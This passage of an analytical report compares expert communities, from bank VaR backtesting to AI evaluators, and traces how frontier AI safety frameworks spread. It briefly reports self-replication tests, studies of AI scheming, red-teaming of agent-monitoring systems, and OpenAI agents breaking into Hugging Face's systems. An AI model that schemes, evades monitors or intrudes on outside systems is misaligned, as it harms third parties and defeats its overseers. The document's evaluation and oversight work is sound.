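The capital requirement is normally three times VaR. Five exceptions add 0.40 to that multiplier, nine add 0.85, and ten or more add 1, which raises the requirement by a third. The 0.40 comes from a rough calculation. Five exceptions in 250 days imply that the model covers 98% of days instead of 99%. If profits and losses follow a normal distribution, a 99% VaR is about 1.14 times a 98% VaR, and 3 × 1.14 is about 3.4.

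The test's accuracy follows from the binomial distribution. The probabilities below come from the committee's own figures:

| Share of days the model really covers | Expected exceptions | Green | Yellow | Red |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% (accurate) | 2.5 | 89% | 11% | less than 0.1% |
| 98% | 5 | 44% | 53% | 3% |
| 97% | 7.5 | 13% | 65% | 22% |
| 95% | 12.5 | 0.5% | 19% | 80% |

An accurate model very rarely ends up in the red zone, but a model that covers only 98% of days has a 44% chance of ending up in the green zone. The committee accepted that no threshold would catch all the bad models without flagging many good ones. It preferred a limited test with clear consequences to purely subjective judgement.

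The calculation also assumes that exceptions on different days are independent, which is least likely to be true in a crisis. During the 2007 to 2009 financial crisis, losses at many banks exceeded VaR much more often than one day in a hundred. The models relied on past prices, and the recent past had been unusually calm.

Suppose, for example, that profits and losses are normally distributed with an average of zero, and that a model correctly sets VaR at 2.33 standard deviations. If the size of daily price movements then doubles and the bank doesn't update its model, the same VaR equals only 1.16 standard deviations. Losses will exceed it on about 12% of days, or 31 days in 250. The year before, the same model would most likely have been in the green zone. A backtest detects this kind of failure only after the losses have begun, so the bank has to hold more capital when it has just lost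 money.

The Basle Committee anticipated the problem in 1996, when it wrote that no VaR model would be immune to changes in market behaviour and that a major change could produce many exceptions in a short time. The weakness persisted even though the experts knew about it, so better information about the method alone would not have prevented the failures.

VaR also ignores how large the worst losses are. Suppose two banks each have a VaR of $10 million and exceed it on 10 days in 1,000. One loses $12 million on each of those days, while the other loses $12 million on nine of them and $500 million on the tenth. Both banks have the same number of exceptions. If a $500 million loss has a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening each day, about 78% of 250-day periods will contain none. The committee told regulators that larger excesses were more worrying, but the zones depend only on the number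 of exceptions.

Expected shortfall accounts for the size of these losses by averaging the losses on the worst days, for instance the worst 1%. In the example, it is $12 million for one bank and $60.8 million for the other. In January 2016, the committee published its final standards for a revised market-risk framework, described in *Minimum capital requirements for market risk* (Management Solutions, 2016). The framework replaced 99% VaR with expected shortfall over the worst 2.5% of outcomes as the main measure for banks' internal models. Under a normal distribution the two are almost equal (2.33 standard deviations for VaR and 2.34 for expected shortfall), so the change matters mainly when extreme losses are more common than a normal distribution implies.

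A bank whose records contain no crisis will underestimate expected shortfall, just as it would underestimate VaR. Expected shortfall is also harder to check, because the worst 2.5% of a year's 250 trading days is only about six days. Regulators still use backtesting, and the Basel Committee's *Guidance on use of the internal models approach* (version effective from January 2022) applies it to individual trading desks.

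### Comparing the three cases

| | Arms control | Recombinant DNA | Bank market risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | Strategists, economists and scientists | Molecular biologists | Banks' risk managers and modellers |
| Route to government | Advisory posts, publications and unofficial meetings with Soviet experts | A public letter, a conference and an NIH committee | Industry comments on a proposed rule |
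| How the method became official | Treaty negotiations | A condition of research funding | Capital rules |
| What could show an error | A nuclear war, or very indirect evidence | Survival tests and experience in thousands of laboratories | Daily results, but rarely the largest losses |
| What changed | No direct test of the theory | Experts relaxed the rules within three years | Regulators changed the measure after a crisis |

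How well the experts corrected their methods depended on more than the amount of feedback they had. Banks had far more data than biologists had in 1977, but used it to answer a less important question. A backtest shows whether a model accurately estimates losses on ordinary bad days, but regulators needed to know whether a bank could survive an extraordinary one. The biologists' tests were closer to the danger they worried about, that a modified bacterium would survive and cause disease.

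It also mattered that the biologists probably started out too cautious. Rules that are too strict slow researchers down every day, which gives them a reason to look for evidence against the rules. A measure that understates risk lets a bank hold less capital, so the bank has little reason to question it until a large loss occurs. The recombinant DNA case is therefore weak evidence that a small group would correct an overly lenient method as quickly.

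Banking also shows that widespread use of a method does not make its results independent. Each bank had its own staff and model, but the banks shared a basic approach and the same recent market history, so many of the models failed together. This fits the prediction that adding people trained in existing methods does little for reliability, but does not test that prediction, because none of the three cases includes a measure of how many experts there were or how independent they were.

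Three cases cannot show how often small expert groups succeed or how reliable their methods usually are. Governments adopted the experts' method in all three, so the comparison leaves out groups that governments ignored. The cases also differ in period, the interests at stake and the secrecy of the subject, among other things, and any of these differences could explain the different results. Much of the evidence also comes from participants. Talbot was an NIH official, and Adler draws on the memoirs and recollections of several arms controllers.

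A single case can disprove a claim that something always or never happens. The recombinant DNA case shows that experts can revise rules they wrote themselves, and the bank market risk case shows that regular checks against real results can miss errors that matter. A more general claim would need comparisons within one field, for example between countries whose biologists worked under different containment rules in the same years.

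## Whether AI evaluators form an epistemic community

Developers, nonprofits, universities and governments all employ people to evaluate advanced AI, and these evaluators trained in subjects as different as virology and computer security. Haas allows an epistemic community to include members from different disciplines, so their varied training does not disqualify them. Besides recognised expertise, they would need shared values, causal beliefs and notions of validity, and a common policy aim.

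Most of the research on these questions covers AI safety researchers, a larger group that includes many people who never run an evaluation. Some evaluators, such as biologists a company hires to test one model, are not part of that group. Findings about AI safety researchers are therefore only indirect evidence about evaluators.

### The size of the field

Estimates of the field's size depend on who counts as a member. EA Crux Project's *Field Building Analysis* estimates that AI safety had the equivalent of 1,100 full-time workers in 2025 (600 technical and 500 non-technical), a figure it takes from an earlier analysis of the field's growth. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller found 20,690 people who had written papers on AI safety or AI ethics for twelve conferences from 2020 to 2025, of whom 4,564 had written at least two. For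 *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*, Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) invited only 92 people to a survey of leading experts, judging expertise by signs such as publications and roles at relevant organisations. They thought the 92 included many of the field's leading experts.

None of these figures is a count of evaluators, who are probably a minority of the 1,100. EA Crux Project puts annual growth since 2020 at 21% for technical workers and 30% for the others. At those rates, people with less than three years in the field would make up about 44% of the technical workers and 54% of the others even if nobody had left.

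Philanthropists gave AI safety between $110 million and $130 million in 2024, according to another analysis that EA Crux Project cites. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* reports that Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) has given more than $205 million since January 2024 to organisations and researchers working on the effects of very advanced AI. The two figures cover different periods and possibly different kinds of work, but they suggest that one funder supplies much of the field's philanthropic money. Neither figure includes what companies and governments spend on evaluations.

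### Shared values

Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues at Princeton University's Center for Information Technology Policy argue that AI safety researchers form an epistemic community. Their 2024 study traces the ideas that brought these researchers together, including effective altruism (a movement that tries to find the ways of doing the most good), longtermism (which gives great weight to people who will live in the far future) and the study of risks to humanity's survival. The study then analyses four channels through which the community develops and spreads its ideas: online community-building (web forums and career advice), forecasts of AI progress, research papers, and prize competitions.

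Their main concern is that the community's culture combines moral convictions with claims to knowledge. They think outsiders need to understand that culture to evaluate the claims, which are gaining influence because members work throughout the technology industry, universities and policy organisations. They also describe how money helped bring these ideas into the mainstream, including money given in 2022 by the Future Fund, a charitable fund of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. The fund closed when FTX went bankrupt, but the community survived, so its members shared more than a source of funding.

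The study by Ahmed and colleagues is good evidence of shared values, but they define an epistemic community more loosely than Haas does. They look for shared values and shared methods of producing knowledge, and leave out causal beliefs and a policy aim. They also set out to describe one community in depth, so the study cannot show how much that community's members differ from other AI researchers.

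Other evidence suggests that evaluators have more varied motives. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include Britain, the United States and the European Union, says its work is partly meant to build trust and support "confident adoption" of AI. A government tester can share those aims without thinking that AI threatens humanity. Even within AI safety, the field's purpose is open to dispute. *What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) argues that the simplest definition, any research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI, conflicts with how researchers and organisations in the field often think and talk about AI safety.

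### A common policy aim

Evaluators agree most clearly about policy. In April and May 2023, Schuett and colleagues asked their 92 experts about 50 practices for companies that want to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds humans across a wide range of cognitive tasks. The 51 who replied (55.4%) rated each practice from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree), and the average rating was 1.39.

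The survey found 98% support for each of five practices: assessing risks before release, testing for dangerous capabilities, commissioning outside audits of models, restricting unsafe uses and red teaming. If all 51 respondents answered those questions, all but one supported each practice. Nobody disagreed with testing for dangerous capabilities.

Staff at AI companies were more favourable overall than other respondents, but not about every practice:

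| Practice | AI companies | Academia | Civil society |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 50 practices | 1.54 | 1.16 | 1.36 |
| Companies scrutinise one another | 1.2 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Independent researchers get access to released models | 1.4 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| Companies notify a government body before release | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| Companies notify affected parties before release | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.3 |

Only the differences in the first row, between the companies and each of the other groups, were statistically significant. Even those are less certain than they look, because the test pooled every rating from groups of 25, 13 and 13 people, and one person's ratings of 50 practices are not independent of each other. The result counts against the idea that outsiders imposed testing on reluctant company staff, although the company employees who answered had a record in safety or governance and may not represent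 their colleagues.

Schuett and colleagues suspect that the abstract wording of their survey raised agreement, and say that they probably favoured experts they already knew. The Unjournal, which organises public reviews of research, commissioned two reviews of the survey. Reinstein and Pacchiardi (2025), in *Unjournal evaluation of "Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance"*, report that both reviewers valued the work but raised concerns about sampling bias and the difference between agreeing with a practice and carrying it out.

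The survey was also part of the policy effort it measured. Some of the 50 practices came from what companies already did or planned, and Schuett and colleagues hoped the results would help turn best practices into standards and laws. The survey's figures are more than three years old, but developers' later conduct supports the central finding, since companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI test for severe risks before release.

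### Causal beliefs

An evaluation supports a policy only if people believe that the ability it measures could lead to harm. The network of government testers, which Britain's AI Security Institute coordinates in 2026, calls a theory of how this could happen a risk model. Members met researchers and companies in San Diego in 2025, and the institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* summarises the results. Participants left open, among other questions, whether evaluations should use risk models at all. Some third-party evaluators use them, but participants pointed out that other evaluations, such as public benchmarks, may not measure risk.

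Agreement is greater in biology. A working group described in a project overview by NTI (2026), a nonprofit concerned with nuclear and biological threats, will distinguish two ways AI could increase danger. It could lower barriers for people with little relevant expertise, or it could extend what capable people can do. Anthropic's two thresholds for biological and chemical weapons rest on much the same distinction. Biology evaluators therefore seem to agree in outline on how harm could happen, but not on how much added risk a given score indicates. Anthropic had to rely on judgement for its higher threshold.

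The 2023 survey has a similar gap. Respondents supported pausing development if a company finds dangerous capabilities, with an average rating of 1.6. Company staff gave a lower average rating (1.4) than the others (1.9), but the difference was not statistically significant. Despite this support, Schuett and colleagues regarded exactly what a company should do after such a finding as an open question.

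*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is a newer and larger survey, but it covers risks instead of evaluations. Researchers consulted 272 experts in three rounds between September and November 2025. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see a summary of everyone's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. The researchers declared a consensus on who is vulnerable to each risk and who is responsible for it only if at least 90% of answers were within one point of the median on a five-point scale and more than 60% matched the median exactly. For judgements on continuous scales, they published averages and distributions without declaring a consensus.

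MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, an overview of the study, reports as a main finding that many AI risks could have catastrophic outcomes. Experts can agree on that without agreeing on which test would reveal the danger. The experts also saw one another's views between rounds, so their 272 final answers provide less evidence than 272 independent answers would.

### Notions of validity

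Government testers have agreed on several criteria for a good evaluation. According to AISI's summary, evaluators should:

- state in advance what they are testing for
- describe their methods fully enough for others to repeat the work
- choose between measuring a model's best performance and its performance in ordinary use, and set up the test accordingly
- check the results, for example by reading transcripts
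- report each evaluation separately and estimate its uncertainty
- consider different languages and cultures

These are mostly rules for running and reporting a test. A developer and a critic could follow all of them and still disagree about whether a score of 0.81 indicates danger. The network has not settled how much evaluators should reveal about dangerous capabilities, what to prioritise with limited time and money, or how to test a complete AI system instead of only the model inside it. *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas*, from the American standards agency NIST, describes the agreed practices more narrowly, as practices for automated evaluations.

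Developers and other evaluators also treat their standards as unfinished. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, drew up its own list of best practices from interviews and workshops with safety experts at its member companies, and presents the list as preliminary in *Early Best Practices for Frontier AI Safety Evaluations*. In *What information should AI evaluators share?*, Canada's industry department, ISED, accepts that developers, third-party evaluators, government agencies and independent researchers will disclose different amounts because they have different interests. In biology, NTI found that published evaluations vary in whether their tasks measure the intended capabilities, which is a basic disagreement about validity.

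Researchers may also disagree in practice about how much checking a claim needs. In *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, Navaie (2026) examined ten papers, three of them on red teaming and safety evaluation. Nine discussed their limitations or remaining risks, but none cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external red-team study of its main claim. Navaie calculated a 95% confidence interval of 0% to 27.8% for the share of papers in the field that cite such a check, and concluded that independent verification cannot be common.

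The sample is very small, and Navaie coded it alone. The measure is also strict, because a new paper can hardly cite a replication that others carry out after reading it. A researcher would need to follow the papers for several years to find out how often anyone verifies their claims. Navaie's planned study of at least 30 papers will have a second coder but use the same measure.

### A partial community

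On this evidence, AI evaluators are at most a partial epistemic community. They largely agree that developers should test for severe risks before release, and many share the values behind that policy. They agree less on causal beliefs and notions of validity, which Dunlop considers essential, and have no agreed way to decide what a result implies or which threshold matters.

In Haas's grid, a group with shared values but no shared causal beliefs is an interest group or a social movement. Those labels do not fit evaluators well either, since the biology specialists have at least an outline of a common causal account. The field may contain several small epistemic communities, each concerned with one kind of risk, within a looser coalition that favours testing. Such a coalition could persuade governments to require evaluations while leaving each government or company to decide what the results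 mean.

### Other groups with relevant expertise

AI ethics researchers study harms such as bias and discrimination in systems that people already use. Some argue that attention to extreme future risks takes talent and money away from work on these harms. AI safety researchers may find recommendations about justice too vague to build into a model. Roytburg and Miller describe both objections and measure how separately the two groups work.

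Their method has three main steps:

1. They collected 102,329 conference papers and searched them for 114 safety terms and 102 ethics terms. A language model then removed irrelevant papers, which left 6,442.
2. They scored each paper and author by the share of matching terms that came from the safety list, so that 1 means only safety, 0 means only ethics, and anything in between is mixed.
3. They mapped which authors had written papers together, using only authors with at least two papers, and compared the map with randomised versions.

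One study of AI safety and ethics researchers found that 83.1% of collaborations were between people in the same group, a tendency called homophily. Safety researchers worked within their own group 73.5% of the time and ethics researchers 68.2%. If authors had chosen partners without regard to group, the overall figure would have been around 50%.

These numbers probably exaggerate the division. Of the 4,564 authors, 51% were mixed, yet the three percentages are almost exactly consistent with every collaboration being between people labelled either safety or ethics. The calculation therefore seems to have left out the mixed authors or assigned each of them to one side. The word lists may also exaggerate the division, because two people who study the same problem but use different vocabularies would be placed in different groups.

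The gap appears smaller when measured by distance. Roytburg and Miller found that 16.9% of possible safety-ethics pairs were connected within five steps of co-authorship, compared with 21.5% when they shuffled the labels at random. The best-connected 1% of authors were on 58.0% of the shortest paths between the groups. With shuffled labels the share was 52.9%, so most of this dependence on a few people comes from the network as a whole rather than the division between safety and ethics.

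The study covers only conference papers. Evaluators publish much of their work in system cards, reports and blog posts, so the results may not apply to them. If evaluators are similarly separate from ethics researchers, few people can relay objections between the two groups.

Algorithmic auditors, who examine AI products for harm to users and the public, overlap with AI ethics researchers. CITP reports that many speakers on third-party evaluation at a virtual workshop in October 2024 wanted legal and technical protection for outside testers, shared terminology and more standardised methods. Legal protection matters most to people who test a product without the developer's invitation. The speakers' policy aims resemble those in the 2023 survey, although they may worry about different harms. Because groups with different values can support the same practice, the spread of auditing is weak evidence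 that any one community caused it.

Measurement scientists focus on whether a test measures what it claims to. The *2026 June "AI Evaluation" Digest* (2026), a newsletter, covers several examples of their work. In one study, arbitrary biases in how models respond to questionnaires accounted for 81–90% of their apparent personalities, compared with 9–16% for humans. Another found about 740 near-duplicate questions in MMLU, a widely used benchmark. Duplicates distort an average score by counting one piece of knowledge several times. This approach has gained official support. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes, a government network, changed its name when it refocused on the science of evaluation.

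Security testers have also influenced the field. AI companies use red teaming and bug bounties (payments to people who report flaws), both established methods in computer security. Breaking into a system proves that it has a weakness, but a failed attempt does much less to show that it is secure. Navaie wants AI safety researchers to similarly treat each safety claim as a conjecture that has to survive serious attempts to refute it. By that standard, a low score on a dangerous-capability benchmark is only weak evidence that a model is safe.

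China is not a member of the government network, so agreement among members is not evidence that Chinese AI safety researchers accept the same standards. If Chinese researchers arrived at similar standards without close contact with the network's members, that would be better evidence for the standards than further agreement among those members.

### Building a profession

Becoming a profession could give evaluators more of the shared norms they lack. In January 2026, Miles Brundage, who previously led policy research at OpenAI, launched the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit think tank that aims to make outside auditing of the most advanced AI effective and universal. In *The Launch of AVERI*, Brundage defines auditing as rigorous outside verification of developers' safety and security claims, along with evaluation of their systems and practices against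 relevant standards.

Under that definition, an auditor might test a model and also check whether a company applied the safeguards it promised, which requires access to confidential information. AVERI's launch coincided with a paper that proposes four AI Assurance Levels, from audits of limited duration to continuous checks designed to detect deception. The levels would indicate how much confidence an audit can support, much as the NIH's four containment levels indicated how much protection a laboratory provided. According to TBPN Digest's *Miles Brundage launches AVERI, an independent AI auditing institute* (2026), Brundage expects insurers and AI companies to create demand for audits, so auditing would not depend on regulation alone.

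Other projects aim at common methods. In June 2026, Evals-Consensus published guidance on how to construct, document, maintain, use and report evaluations, according to the *2026 June "AI Evaluation" Digest*. The project developed the guidance through a public consultation and the Delphi method, and individuals and organisations around the world signed an accompanying statement. The government network also completed its first best-practice document, for third-party evaluators, at about the time of a 2026 meeting in Seoul. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (2026) considers these evaluators crucial to trust in advanced AI. Members at the Seoul meeting also discussed unresolved problems in evaluating agents (AISI, 2026).

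In July 2026 Navaie proposed a code of eight principles for AI safety research, including independent verification and an explicit account of uncertainty. Reviewers would rate a paper on each principle using a three-level scale. A four-level disclosure scale would let researchers withhold dangerous or commercially confidential details while giving others something to check. Navaie presents the code as a way to make claims auditable and does not claim that it can certify a system as safe.

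In a trial on eight papers, the scoring system achieved a kappa of 0.79. Kappa measures how much ratings agree beyond chance, with 1 as perfect agreement, so a value of 0.79 means people can apply the scores fairly consistently. The trial did not test whether papers with high scores are more often right. Navaie recognises that the first researchers to adopt the code would take on burdens that their rivals avoid, and suggests that institutions help solve this problem.

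*NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) proposes a similar task for NeurIPS, a major machine-learning conference. The paper draws lessons from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assesses climate research for governments, and recommends pilot projects that would leave room for debate and uncertainty. It says that AI researchers' views vary widely on many subjects. A consensus process at such a broad conference would therefore probably produce fewer recommendations than one among evaluators, but agreement there would be more informative.

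All these efforts could make evaluators more cohesive and so, on Cross's account, more persuasive. Navaie's independent checks would probably improve reliability more than shared terminology or training would.

### Insularity and shared funding

Transformer, a publication about AI, describes AI safety as a field with close professional and personal ties. Many researchers live in London or the San Francisco Bay Area, and some have friends or partners at the companies whose models they study. METR's founder and several of its researchers came from AI companies, and it also hired people from funding and recruiting organisations linked to effective altruism. Some programmes that train new researchers have funders with the same links. Coefficient Giving is Transformer's primary funder, so this criticism comes partly from within the network it describes.

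Critics think these ties affect the research. One group, quoted in Transformer, studied claims that AI systems scheme against their users and found that a small set of overlapping authors had written most of the papers. The group warned that concerned researchers may read too much into signs of dangerous behaviour, and compared the field to ape language research 50 years ago, when hopeful scientists overinterpreted what the animals did. Specialists in language processing complain that newcomers to AI safety rediscover existing methods because they do not engage with established academic conferences.

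Researchers have practical reasons for working outside academic peer review. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the evaluation organisation Apollo Research, says that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, which is a long time in AI. Academic reviewers are overworked, and some hand their reviewing to ChatGPT. Until recently, many academics also saw extreme AI risks as a fringe concern, so people worried about them turned to one another. Informal discussion on forums such as LessWrong can be fast and detailed. Sources interviewed by the publication Transformer generally thought that people handled conflicts of interest in good faith.

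These replies explain the close ties better than they answer the criticism, since colleagues acting in good faith can still make the same mistake. The academic alternative has weaknesses too, and peer review in computer science may not catch many of the errors insiders miss.

Company employees face the opposite pressure. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that communications, policy and legal staff searched draft papers for unflattering implications, and that expecting this review affected which projects people took on. These pressures might lead nonprofit researchers to overstate a danger and company researchers to understate it. These biases would not reliably cancel out, because the groups often study different questions and only the companies have full access to their models.

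Third-party evaluators have difficulty finding money that carries no conflict of interest. AVERI accepts free use of models from the leading developers but no cash, according to TBPN Digest. It has raised $7.5 million, some of it from employees of AI companies, The Decoder reports. AllMind's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* also lists Coefficient Giving and the AI Underwriting Company among the donors. This mix of donors makes AVERI less dependent on any one of them, but some may still have an interest in what auditors conclude or in how much auditing is needed.

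Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* calls philanthropic support unpredictable and insufficient, and proposes that the leading companies pay into a common fund. The Frontier Model Forum would start the fund with money from its founding members. An evaluator would then not depend on the one company whose model it tests, but the industry would still be paying for its own assessment. The assessors' independence would depend largely on whether the companies could choose them or withdraw money after an unwelcome result.

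## How evaluation practices spread among AI developers

In early 2023, ARC Evals, a project of the nonprofit Alignment Research Center, tested whether versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude could copy themselves and acquire resources without human help. The models could not, but this left open what a developer should do if a later model could. ARC Evals proposed an answer on 26 September 2023 in a post on "responsible scaling policies", now more often called frontier safety frameworks. That December, it became an independent nonprofit and renamed itself METR, according to METR's list of its posts.

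The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses the term "if-then commitment" for a framework's link between test results and safeguards. Frameworks also commonly require an analysis of the risk that remains once the safeguards are in place.

Anthropic published the first framework in the same month as the ARC Evals post. By December 2025 there were twelve, which METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares:

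| Published | Company and framework |
|---|---|
| September 2023 | Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy |
| December 2023 | OpenAI, Preparedness Framework |
| May 2024 | Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework |
| By February 2025 | Amazon, Frontier Model Safety Framework; G42, Frontier AI Safety Framework; Meta, Frontier AI Framework; Microsoft, Frontier Governance Framework; xAI, Risk Management Framework |
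| By December 2025 | Cohere, Secure AI Frontier Model Framework; Magic, AGI Readiness Policy; Naver, AI Safety Framework; NVIDIA, Frontier AI Risk Assessment |

The last two rows give the dates of METR's lists, and some of these companies published earlier. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* already counted four frameworks in September 2024.

The total has probably changed little since December 2025. The *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks, covers nine leading companies. Five had a framework, and all were already on METR's list. Mistral, DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai had none. The count covers only published frameworks, so it could miss a framework that a developer supplied to the EU's AI Office without publishing it.

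### The first adopters and the Seoul deadline

Anthropic had no other developer's framework to copy, so its adoption of one fits the theory of epistemic communities better than diffusion between developers. Outside specialists supplied a causal belief (dangerous abilities may appear as models improve) and a policy that followed from it. *A Grading Rubric* credits METR with a "crucial role" in popularising frameworks. But Anthropic's policy and the post appeared within weeks of each other, so the company and the evaluators may have developed the idea together.

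OpenAI published a safety policy three months after Anthropic did, and Google DeepMind published one after eight months. Anthropic's policy had produced few results by then, so the two companies are unlikely to have learned from its results. More plausibly, they emulated a respected rival that had just acted. Governments could also have prompted all three policies. Companies had issued statements about their safety policies for the AI summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, and several had made voluntary commitments to the White House that year.

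Google DeepMind's own account gives some support to the common-cause explanation. Weidinger and colleagues name the White House commitments as one influence on which risks the company evaluates, alongside internal priorities, research on foreseeable harms, and experience with earlier models. Two internal councils also request evaluation work. When reviewers of early multimodal models (which handle images as well as text) saw a need for better measures of bias, the company adopted existing tests and developed new ones.

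Weidinger and colleagues mention other developers mainly to show that studies of how people interact with AI are practical, since several leading laboratories had already run such experiments. This is a limited kind of learning, because it concerns whether a method can be carried out, not whether it reduces harm. Their account covers safety evaluations in general, not the decision to adopt a framework, and a company has little reason to write that it copied a rival.

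At the Seoul summit in May 2024, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four more joined later. Each promised to publish a framework before the Paris summit in February 2025. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024), only three of the original sixteen had published detailed policies before signing. METR's list of 8 February 2025 named eight companies, so the number of frameworks had at least doubled in about five months.

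The commitments were voluntary and carried no penalty, although a cluster of adoptions before a deadline is a sign of coercion. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* shows that eight of the twenty signatories still had no framework for severe risks in December 2025. Six had published nothing of the kind, IBM had summarised its existing governance practices, and Samsung had written a framework for AI that runs on its devices. Public pressure from governments therefore explains the timing of the adoptions, while emulation may explain why companies signed at all.

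METR also made it easier to comply. Its *Published company policies* offers draft frameworks and help to any laboratory considering one. SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates developers' risk management, helped write the framework of G42, a company in the United Arab Emirates. Two companies' frameworks may therefore be alike because their writers had the same advisers or started from the same draft, even if neither company looked at the other's framework.

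Legal pressure came later. California has required large developers to publish a framework since January 2026, as Anthropic's *Sharing our compliance framework for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act* (2025) explains. The Future of Life Institute reports that five companies published or updated fuller frameworks as American and European deadlines approached. All five had a framework before the Californian law took effect, so legal pressure can explain some of what they added but not why they first adopted frameworks.

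### Similar texts

The frameworks overlap most in the dangers they test for. In METR's summary, 11 of the 12 cover biological or chemical weapons and 11 cover some form of malicious cyber activity. Only six include automated AI research, in which a model speeds up the development of its successors. Cohere's framework concentrates on harms such as malware, child sexual exploitation and discriminatory outputs, and it is the only one that does not cover biological or chemical weapons.

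The biological thresholds are also similar. Anthropic's lower threshold in 2025 covered help for people with "basic technical backgrounds", as did its later CB-1. OpenAI's "High" level covers help for novices with a basic relevant technical background, and Microsoft's "High" level includes help for people with a scientific or technical education. All three companies set a further level for novel weapons.

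Developers could have arrived at this scale independently, because spreading known weapons and inventing new ones are two obvious ways for a model to add to the danger. But OpenAI and Microsoft both use "Critical" for a model that helps an expert develop a "highly dangerous novel threat", and this shared wording suggests borrowing. The two companies are business partners, so they may have shared the wording without relying on each other's published texts.

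Small differences in how developers word their thresholds can change whether a model reaches them. OpenAI compares a model's help with the tools available in 2021. Meta bases its thresholds on whether a model would "uniquely" enable a threat scenario. If a new model gives novices substantial help, but only as much as a rival's model already does, it could reach OpenAI's threshold, because the rival's model did not exist in 2021, and still fall below Meta's.

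The frameworks also differ on when to repeat a test. Anthropic's 2025 policy set a fixed interval between tests and a limit on how much more computing power could go into a model before it was tested again. Microsoft promised to re-evaluate models at least every six months, and Naver every three months or whenever performance increased sixfold.

Developers also differ on what they commit to do after a bad result. Amazon promised to apply appropriate safeguards once a model crosses a threshold. OpenAI requires safeguards before deployment for models at the "High" level and during development for models at the "Critical" level. Meta went further and promised to stop development if it could not mitigate a critical risk. METR found conditions for halting deployment in nine frameworks and conditions for halting development in eight.

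METR's counts record whether a framework contains an element, not how precise it is. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the same twelve companies on 65 criteria that SaferAI had adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The two sets of results look very different:

| Element | Companies that include it | How specific the commitments are |
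|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | 9 of 12 | All 12 scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept |
| Drawing out a model's full abilities | 7 of 12 | Scores ranged from 0% (five companies) to 90% (OpenAI) |
| Frequency of evaluations | 9 of 12 | Seven scored 10% or less |
| Safeguards on deployment | 12 of 12 | The highest score was 40% |
| Accountability | 12 of 12 | Seven scored 0% on internal audit |

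METR counted nine companies under the frequency of evaluations, but only five companies scored above 10% for it, so at least four of the nine scored 10% or less. Most scores for outside testing were also low. Anthropic scored 50% and OpenAI 25% on letting third parties replicate evaluations, but no company scored above 25% on letting them vet the methods. All twelve companies scored 0% on committing to let outsiders publish their findings without interference.

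Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. Stelling and colleagues calculated that a company would score 54%, three times the median, if it adopted the best commitment that any of the twelve had made on each criterion. That gap should be smaller if companies had been learning from the best parts of one another's frameworks. Companies have adopted the general form of a framework much more widely than its most demanding commitments.

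These scores depend on subjective judgements and on the assumption that AI companies should give the same assurances as much older industries. SaferAI's work for G42, which had the second-highest score for risk governance, is also a possible source of bias. The objection about older industries applies less to the gap between 18% and 54%, because that gap compares companies with what their peers had already promised.

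### Similar practice at a few companies

Similar written promises do not establish that companies test their models in similar ways, because a company can keep a vague promise thoroughly or ignore a precise one. The 2026 system cards from Anthropic and OpenAI do share features, including two levels of biological danger and a test named AAV capsid packaging. SecureBio has also supplied or run tests for both companies.

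In its AI safety index, the Future of Life Institute found similar core evaluation practices at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. All three test versions of their models that lack the usual safeguards, work with outside testers and pay people who report flaws. Practices are weaker elsewhere. One of the index's reviewers found "gaping holes" in the evaluations at xAI, which had published no data on automated AI research. Meta had expanded its testing but did not test for manipulation.

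Even the leading companies have gaps in their testing. None had run a human uplift trial on the flagship model that the index examined, although METR reports that Anthropic ran such trials for an earlier model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The companies have kept using quicker and cheaper automated tests instead. OpenAI disclosed that its staff used models widely for a period before outside testing was finished.

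The index draws on company disclosures up to 3 June 2026, most of which it cannot verify. Its grades reflect the views of seven reviewers, who could weight the evidence as they chose. Its findings about who ran which test are more useful here than the grades.

The practice of having outside testers attack the systems a developer uses to monitor its own AI agents spread between Anthropic and OpenAI in a way that fits learning. In March 2026, METR reported that one of its staff had spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's monitoring systems and had found several new vulnerabilities. In October, METR reported that a similar three-week exercise at OpenAI, with a second tester from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, had also found new vulnerabilities.

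OpenAI could have read the results from Anthropic before it agreed. But in July its agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, which gave it a separate reason to test its monitoring. METR may also have offered both companies the same service. An internal OpenAI document that cited the March findings would be evidence that OpenAI learned from them rather than acting for one of these other reasons.

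### The retreat from pausing

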